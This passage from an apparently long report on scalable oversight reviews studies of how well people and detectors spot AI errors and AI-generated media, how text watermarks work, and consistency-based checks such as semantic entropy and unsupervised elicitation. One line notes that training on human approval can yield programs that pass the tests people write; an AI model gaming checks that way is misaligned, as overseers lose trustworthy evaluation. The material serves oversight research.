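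Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had altered. The experts objected to 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. If only 1% of ratings were wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, about 4% of their objections would be justified. The experts also did not always act on the problems they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

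### Judging whether a machine made it

Most people cannot tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on this. In six of them, a total of 4,600 participants tried to identify AI-written descriptions of people and were right 50% to 52% of the time. Training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, to only about 55%. People judging poems were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

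The same review cites a very different result from 2025, in which people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away. General familiarity does not seem to have this effect. In *As Good As A Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) showed 1,276 people a mixture of real and synthetic images, audio and video, at about the pace of ordinary browsing. Those who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media were right 51.9% of the time, and those who called themselves unfamiliar were right 51.1% of the time. This is probably because people who write with a chatbot every day see a lot of text that they know to be AI-generated, while people who have only read about deepfakes have had no such practice.

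Participants in Cooke and colleagues' study were 51.2% accurate overall, but they had a strong tendency to believe that items were real. They recognized only 38.8% of the synthetic items. They recognized 64.6% of the authentic ones, which would mean a false-alarm rate of about 35% if they were used as a check for synthetic media. All of the synthetic items dated from before 2023, so people might do even worse today.

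At least for faces, images from newer generators are not always harder to identify as fake. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on images from five generators. Each participant judged ten images one at a time, watched a short training video, answered practice questions with explanations, and then judged ten new images. Half of the images in each test were real photographs. The training covered all five generators for some participants, and only the generator whose images they would see for others.

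| Image generator | Accuracy before and after general training | Accuracy before and after training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

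Faces from the two newest generators were the easiest to recognize as generated, probably because they looked too polished. General training didn't help people judge GPT-5 images, and it made them worse at judging Stable Diffusion images, which didn't fit the cues it taught well. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, Guo and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy. However, the images came straight from the generators, and someone trying to deceive people could choose the least polished ones or retouch them.

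Synthetic speech is harder for raters to detect. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark any parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial, replaying each clip as often as they liked. They marked 8.3% of the audio in fully synthetic clips, not far above the 3.6% they wrongly marked in authentic ones. When only parts of a clip were synthetic, they marked 29.3% of those parts, perhaps because they could compare them with the real speech around them. Yet the same listeners rated the fully synthetic voices as clearly worse in quality than the authentic ones, so they had evidently heard some difference but did not treat it as a sign of fakery.

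Groups of raters do not necessarily do better than individuals. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos, paying crowd workers £1.50 to judge four videos in a target time of ten minutes. Half of the videos came from AV-Deepfake1M, a collection of short clips, and half from the Trusted Media Challenge, whose clips run about a minute. Three quarters of the videos from each collection were manipulated.

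| | AV-Deepfake1M | Trusted Media Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated videos missed, single judgments | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Manipulated videos missed, majority vote of ten | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Authentic videos flagged, single judgments | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Authentic videos flagged, majority vote of ten | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Voting removed most of the false alarms but increased the misses, partly because Soprano and colleagues counted a five-to-five tie as a verdict of authentic. With that rule, ten independent judges who each miss a fake 54.7% of the time would miss it together about 73% of the time, which is close to what happened on the first collection. On the second, ten independent judges would have missed about 29% of the fakes if every video had been equally difficult. The vote missed 44.4% because some videos fooled nearly everyone and others fooled almost nobody. Giving more weight to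 workers who had done well on other videos reduced the misses to 63.9% and 33.3% on the two collections, but raised false alarms to 25% and 16.7%.

Feedback helps raters a little. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two collections, told them the right answer after every judgment, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second, even though participants had already seen every answer. They changed their verdict on about three videos in ten, sometimes from right to wrong, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In earlier research, automated detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the first collection's videos. Since the second round used no new videos, the experiment cannot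 show whether people learned to recognize deepfakes or only remembered some of the answers.

### Causes of error and possible remedies

Lack of time is the easiest cause to fix. The passages in the 2024 reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but evaluators had three minutes. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could have avoided these errors by reading the passage. Time may also explain some of the missed defects in the coding experiment, where participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference does not prove that participants would have caught more by working more slowly.

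Paying raters more can get them to spend more time and attention, but there is little evidence that it otherwise improves their judgment. Evaluators in the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one and still made many mistakes, although there was no comparison group paid a flat fee. Soprano and colleagues cite an experiment on political deepfakes in which people offered incentives still did only slightly better than chance.

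Training works when raters lack knowledge that can be taught. In the clearest example, a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions raised accuracy on GPT-5 face images from 82% to 94%. But the knowledge has to fit the task. Recognizing a chatbot's style doesn't help a rater check its claims, and in the coding experiment, people who regularly used agents were no better than others at catching defects. Majority voting works poorly when only a few raters have the relevant expertise, because the others outvote them.

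Neither training raters nor pooling their votes can supply information they weren't shown. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, an agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Ten people reading the same log would probably have made the same mistake, and looking at the cart would have corrected any of them. Several participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a record of its successful steps leaves out. Raters therefore need to see the original evidence, in a form short enough that they will use it.

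Fluent style is harder to counter because it affects even raters who have the time and evidence they need. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on the length, formality and number of citations of a chatbot's answers. People who checked the browser agent's work often accepted wrong results because the steps seemed reasonable, and accuracy was lowest with the flowchart, which emphasized the steps. Since all raters read the same persuasive text, a vote is likely to confirm the mistake. Careful raters can use checks that do not depend on style, such as running a program on test inputs, but training on human approval can also produce programs that pass the tests people tend to write.

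Some signals, such as a watermark, are completely imperceptible, so neither practice nor a larger panel of raters would help. Others become visible when the image is enlarged. StyleGAN3, for example, leaves small diamond-shaped patterns in skin, so a zoom button gives raters a cue they would otherwise lack. In the speech experiment, listeners' quality ratings separated real from synthetic voices better than their explicit marks did, so averaging quality ratings over many people might reveal more than a vote on authenticity.

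### Applying the results to professional raters

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers, students or volunteers who spent an hour or less on an unfamiliar task. Professional raters work from written guidelines and may judge the same kind of output for months. They could well do better, given how much the programmers improved after a single round of results and how long the training on faces lasted, but fatigue could also make them do worse. Soprano and colleagues had workers judge eight videos in a row in a pilot study, then halved the number after finding signs that longer assignments led to more misses. The published results also come from unusually attentive people. Of the 152 who attempted the speech experiment, only 50 passed checks that they had listened properly and followed the instructions.

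Errors were also far more common than in ordinary use. Four of the six programming tasks contained a defect, and three quarters of the crowd workers' videos were fakes. People who are told to look for errors and keep finding them are probably more vigilant than a rater who sees one in every thousand outputs. Erscoi and Kinnunen make a similar point about their listeners, who had been primed by the instructions to be suspicious. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial verification tasks, and that research on how people supervise AI in their work has only begun.

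Experiments on correctness have a further limit, which better recruitment would not remove. To count a rater's mistakes, researchers need an answer key, so they can include only errors that somebody has planted or found. The data therefore omit the errors that matter most for scalable oversight, which are those no available expert would recognize. Experiments on origin avoid this problem because the researchers know which items came from a machine, even when nobody can tell by looking.

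## Tests of statistical signatures

Programs that look for statistical signatures now recognize most text that an AI wrote from start to finish, including text that people mistake for human writing. They are less reliable on edited text and on video. They detect origin, not whether an item is true, safe or good. When raters compare two chatbot answers, both come from a model, so a perfect origin detector would flag both and have an AUROC of 0.5 for identifying the right one.

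### How the checks work

One kind of text check measures how predictable a passage is. A language model reads the passage and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The usual summary is perplexity, which for a text of *T* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly produce probable words. Human writing on routine subjects also tends to have low perplexity, so a simple cutoff would unfairly flag some of it. A detector called Binoculars therefore divides a passage's perplexity by a second number, which measures how improbable one language model's predictions for that passage are under another model.

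Unlike Binoculars, which needs no examples of AI writing, trained classifiers learn from thousands of labeled human and AI texts. The best known is Pangram, a commercial product whose developer has also released a smaller open model. An attentive reader can spot some of the patterns a classifier learns, such as frequent use of certain phrases, but its score also combines many that are too faint to notice.

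Image generators can leave regularities in the finest detail of a picture, where brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A program can separate this high-frequency noise from the visible content and train a classifier on it. Video offers further signals. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026) tracked the activity of facial muscles and measured how regularly their speed and acceleration changed.

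### Watermarks

A watermark makes a language model favor words on a secret "green" list, so detecting it doesn't depend on natural differences between human and machine writing. In one setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, the list contains a quarter of the vocabulary at each step. Treating each word as one token, 200 words written without the watermark should contain about 200 × 0.25 = 50 listed words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1. A text with 80 listed words is therefore (80 − 50)/6.1 ≈ 4.9 standard deviations above chance, though no reader would notice the excess. About two in a million unwatermarked texts of this length would reach 80.

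Short passages give much weaker evidence. If 40% of the words are again on the list, a 50-word text has 20 listed words where chance predicts 12.5. That is only 2.4 standard deviations above chance, and unwatermarked text would score at least that high more than 1% of the time. Mixed authorship has the same effect. If the model writes half of the 200 words and a person writes the rest, the expected count is 40 + 25 = 65, which is also 2.4 standard deviations above 50. The mixed text would have to be four times as long to give evidence as strong as 200 words written entirely by the model.

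*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a tournament. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the last one left becomes the next token. Averaged over seeds, each token is exactly as likely as it would have been without the watermark. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is unusually high.

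Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million responses with and without the watermark in live traffic to Gemini, Google's chatbot. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment shows that the watermark does not make answers noticeably worse. It did not measure how often a detector would find the watermark in text that people had copied, shortened or revised.

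In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) independently measured detection using the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, the AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models, barely better than guessing. Code often allows only one correct next token, so the tournament has no alternatives to choose from, and most of the programs were short. The study used the simplest detector, a plain average of the scores, and a trained one might do better.

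Outsiders cannot measure the error rates of a company's watermark detector without access to it. New Claude models have used a version of SynthID-Text since August 2026, when a European Union rule on marking AI content took effect. Anthropic promised a public detection service in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), but most people still had no way to test for the watermark in late November, according to Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026).

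*Watermarking* (2026) proposes a calibration method that sets separate limits on a detector's false alarms and misses. Google's released detector has a third verdict, "uncertain", for scores between those for the other two.

### Text without a watermark

The best results for unmarked text come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They assembled 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model that was given the text and asked to judge it, each identified 97% of the fully AI-written documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found a similarly low false-alarm rate for Pangram's previous version. They tested it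 on web pages collected before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake.

| Human-written text | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9,687 English documents from public collections | Pangram 4.1 | 0% |
| The same documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% |
| 20,100 web pages from before 2022 | Pangram 4 | 0.01% |
| English web pages from before 2022 | Pangram's open model | 4.5% |
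| The same pages | Binoculars | 3.0% |
| Pages from before 2022 in English and another language | Pangram's open model | 28.5% |
| The same pages | Binoculars | 2.8% |

Visokay and colleagues set the open model's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a standard English test set. On real web pages, the model flagged human text several times as often, apparently because page templates triggered it. The researchers estimate that about 20% of bilingual pages contained AI text by August 2026. If the open model catches 72% of these, the share it caught in a benchmark of English AI text, and its false-alarm rate has not changed, about six in ten of its flags on bilingual pages are wrong.

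Binoculars has a different weakness, which is short text. It wrongly flagged 6.9% of English pages with 500 to 900 characters but only 1.3% of those with 1,800 or more. Because the two detectors work so differently, their false alarms were independent. Both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected if the false alarms were independent. Requiring both detectors to flag a page reduced the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

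AI texts that are hard for the open model to detect tend to be hard for Binoculars too. On the same English benchmark, the open model missed 28% of AI texts and Binoculars missed 27%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 8% of the texts, but both missed 13%, a correlation of 0.27. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their combined estimate because its misses were even more correlated with those of the open model, which is from the same company, so including both would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

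Text detectors have so far kept working as new models appear. On 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended, Desai and colleagues found accuracy at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. A language model used as a detector can also quote the passages behind its verdict for a rater to read, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes wrote that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the era of chatbots. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

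### Edited text and false accusations

Most disputes concern text that a person and a model produced together. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on scientific abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after a language model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These flags are correct if the question is whether a model touched the text, but they are false accusations if the rules allow help with grammar.

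In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded every edit while 99 people wrote texts, most of them with a model's help, which showed where each word came from. GPTZero flagged 11.5% of the documents in which the model had supplied less than half the words, Pangram flagged 15.5%, and seven of the eight open detectors flagged more than 95%. Dycke and colleagues then applied a rule like those at many universities, under which a model may polish sentences but not write them. A finished sentence does not show what the writer asked the model to do, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 54% of the sentences that this rule allows, while Pangram wrongly flagged 60%.

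The error rate also depends on how institutions interpret the verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT was released. GPTZero labeled few of them "AI", but false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

Watermarks don't settle such cases either. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation by Claude carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. Someone who writes a report in Polish and has Claude translate it will seem to have used AI far more than a colleague who had Claude correct an English draft.

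Detectors falsely accuse some groups of writers more often than others. Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that detectors flag non-native English writers more often because a limited vocabulary makes their sentences more predictable. Errors can be extreme in languages that a detector was not built for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) found that one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh, and on average gave human text higher AI scores than machine text. Recalibrating other detectors on Kazakh reduced false alarms to about 1%, but much of the machine-written text then passed. A watermark test avoids this bias because it checks for a key rather than a style, although watermarks may be easier to detect in some languages than in others.

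People can weaken both kinds of signature to hide a text's origin, so a negative result does not prove that a person wrote the text.

### Video from new generators

Deepfake detectors perform poorly on clips from generators that were not in their training data. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors on clips from newer generators. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One detector that had scored 0.996 in its developers' tests scored 0.69 here. A detector that uses high-frequency noise averaged 0.63. On the hardest generator, no detector scored above 0.56.

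People's pooled ratings scored 0.93 on the same clips. Each clip's rating averaged the opinions of about 17 people, so one rater would do worse, and the test used only 20 different videos from each type of generator. Still, the signals these detectors read had become less useful than what people could see. Hasan and colleagues explain that many detectors learned the flaws of an older type of generator, and that newer ones based on diffusion, which turns random noise into an image step by step, do not leave the same flaws.

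Some detectors do worse when a video loses detail. Compression removes fine variation, which is where many signatures are. When Hasan and colleagues tested people and detectors on the clips at two resolutions, AUROC was more than 0.08 higher on the sharper versions for people and for one detector. Two other detectors did worse on the sharper versions.

Murphy and colleagues' facial-movement classifier had an AUROC of 0.69. It wrongly flagged 6 of 29 real videos of speakers showing emotion and 13 of 18 real videos of speakers showing none, probably because a calm face moves too little to give a clear signal. People who judged the same movements agreed with the classifier more on emotional videos, but relied on different cues. Because the cues differ, pairing people with the classifier could be useful if the classifier became accurate enough.

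### When origin helps a rater

It helps to know an item's origin when its value depends on who produced it. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), an early text watermark from 2011 was presumably meant to keep Google's own machine translations out of the training data for later systems. Even good machine translations were unwanted there, because Google needed examples of how people translate.

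A developer collecting human feedback pays raters for judgments that are independent of the model. If a rater pastes the question into a chatbot and submits its answer, the feedback may repeat the errors it was meant to catch. Suppose raters submit 10,000 explanations of their choices, 1,000 of which were written by a model. A detector with the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured would find about 970 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about one human-written explanation. A detector with rates like those of Pangram's open model, which has a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, would find 720 and wrongly flag 405.

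Even the weaker detector can estimate how much of the feedback is AI-written without accusing anyone. If *q* is the share of explanations flagged, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the true share is

b = (q − f) / (d − f).

The detector flags 1,125 of the 10,000, so b = (0.1125 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045) = 10%, which is correct. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction for the web. The correction works only if the developer has measured both error rates on similar writing, such as explanations that raters wrote under supervision.

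Raters' comments are harder to check than benchmark documents. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words, while a comment may be a sentence or two. Many raters also write in a second language and may use a model only to correct their English, so a flag better justifies asking a rater how they worked than withholding their pay. A watermark would give firmer evidence, but only for text from models whose detector the developer can use; Anthropic's key, for example, cannot identify text from another company's chatbot.

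A rater can also restate a model's opinion in their own words. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could detect this, using a small set of stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that the ideas came from an AI in 98% of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. If the rater just clicks the answer that a chatbot recommended, there is no text to examine. The developer could instead include questions with known answers and look for raters who make the same mistakes as a particular model more often than chance would explain.

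## Tests of consistency constraints

When a model's answers violate a consistency constraint, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues built a general test on this idea. A person picks related inputs and states a rule that the correct answers must follow. For example, the probabilities for a question and its negation must add up to one. A program then searches for inputs on which the model's answers break the rule.

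### Chess, forecasts and legal decisions

Leela Chess Zero, the chess engine in the study, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Some changes should leave the rating almost the same. For example, a board without pawns plays the same way after a rotation, and making the only legal move does not change a player's chances.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
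|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, appearing in 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance because White now had an opportunity for checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as far before rating a position reduced the contradictions only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did, so a low rate on random inputs is weak evidence about the rate on inputs chosen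 to provoke them.

For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5, strong contradictions | GPT-4, strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| World records and running totals move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
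| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much better than the older model on the simple rules but only a little better on Bayes' rule, so harder constraints may keep exposing errors after models learn to satisfy the simple ones. Reducing one kind of contradiction did not reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, strong contradictions on negations fell to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose to 17.3%.

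In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers think it contradicted itself less here because each case had only a few features, which made it easy to follow a simple rule. The model could follow such a rule consistently and still make bad legal decisions. Another model, trained to recognize human rights violations, rarely changed its verdict when the researchers reworded a random fact, but half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped when they reworded the fact it relied on most.

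### Inconsistency as a sign of inaccuracy

A contradiction proves that a model made a mistake, but not that the model is less accurate than another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate ones. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. If the model gives an event the probability *p* and its negation the probability *q*, this profit is

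V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when *p* and *q* add up to one. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, the level the researchers counted as a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but give 0.057, because the same gap matters more close to certainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, reached the violation level on more than half of its negation pairs.

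The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The table shows how closely inconsistency tracked the Brier score across forecasters built on eight models from 2024. It excludes forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time.

| Rule | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
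|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities was a good guide to accuracy, but on news questions, forecasters that violated the negation rule more tended to be more accurate. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Their error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so on this measure of inconsistency, the ten rules together were only slightly more informative than the exam. A different measure of inconsistency did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All of these correlations compare forecasters with one another, so they can help a developer choose between two models but not decide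 which of one model's forecasts to believe.

Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for related questions with nearby ones that a trader could not exploit. These repairs reduced violations of the rule they targeted, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly, and a repair can make a forecast less accurate. For example, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite become about 45% and 55%. The two are now consistent, but if the event was almost certain, its forecast has moved further from the truth.

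### Asking the same question many times

Another kind of check needs no related questions. A program asks the model the same thing several times and measures whether the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, if a share *pₖ* of the answers falls into group *k*, the semantic entropy is

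−Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy over meanings is 0 when ten answers all mean the same thing, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy that treated each wording as a different answer scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Grouping answers by meaning can produce errors. In one case, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers to a question about when a television service had launched.

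Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and warn that it does not help when a model has learned a falsehood from its training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect* by sampling 15 extra answers to each question and separating the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tended to look more reliable than the right ones.

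Repeated errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's answers to a question all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, the check will miss a growing share of their errors.

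### Using consistency in place of human labels

When human labels are unreliable, developers could instead train on labels that agree with one another. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper from 2022, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" in one version and "No" in another, and records the model's activations for both. The probe turns these into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true, and training minimizes

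loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second is large when neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions, not just truth. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version of a question and 0 for the "No" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Probes meant to learn whether a review was positive did no better than chance, and many identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion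 of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. These probes resemble the human simulator described earlier, which reports what a person would believe.

A probe can score well on consistency without tracking the truth. Gorbett and colleagues found that a CCS probe could reach a loss of about 0.0001 just by detecting whether the last word was "Yes" or "No", while probes that tracked the truth had losses of about 0.01. Anyone choosing the probe with the lowest loss would therefore have chosen one that didn't track the truth.

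Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a set the score

U = α · Σ log P(label | all other labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor start. The developer then trains the model on the resulting labels.

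| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

In the third row, ICM beat the crowd workers' labels. Each training label came from one person, while the answer key was a majority vote of four people, so the result shows that ICM can remove noise from individual judgments. It doesn't show that ICM can correct a mistake most people make. The last row is better evidence that ICM can exceed raters' abilities, because the researchers knew the true answers and five people who tried the task were right only 60% of the time.

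Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison doesn't show which one people would have preferred. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality.

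Later work supports the basic finding but questions how much ICM itself contributes. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) matched the performance of reference labels on average across six models and four datasets concerned with human values. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the original model is already a good approximation of the data. But *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) could not reproduce the original results with the same settings. On the task of choosing the better reply, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and nobody would know when to stop without reference labels to check against.

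Simpler methods came close to the published scores. For choosing the better reply, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it correctly labeled ones, so no labeling method could improve the results much. On the misconceptions task, the consistency rule revealed that certain answers had the same true label, so the algorithm could label all of them by recognizing one obvious falsehood.

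Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Because ICM is slow, they replaced it with a faster method that had produced labels of similar accuracy, and they also tested CCS and several others. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a math problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

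The methods also had trouble detecting rare failures, which matter most for oversight. The researchers trained them on computer commands of which at least 99% were safe, then tested how well they could pick out malicious ones. No method that relied only on those unlabeled commands exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on a large model, but only 0.67 on a small one. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers might not notice when these methods fail, because they would use them where they have no answers to check against.

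### Proving shared errors without labels

Contradictions can also reveal mistakes that two judges share. Measuring shared error normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove part of it without one. They tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from five families and ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They read each model's verdict in two ways: from the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked if a claim was true, and from a probe on its activations.

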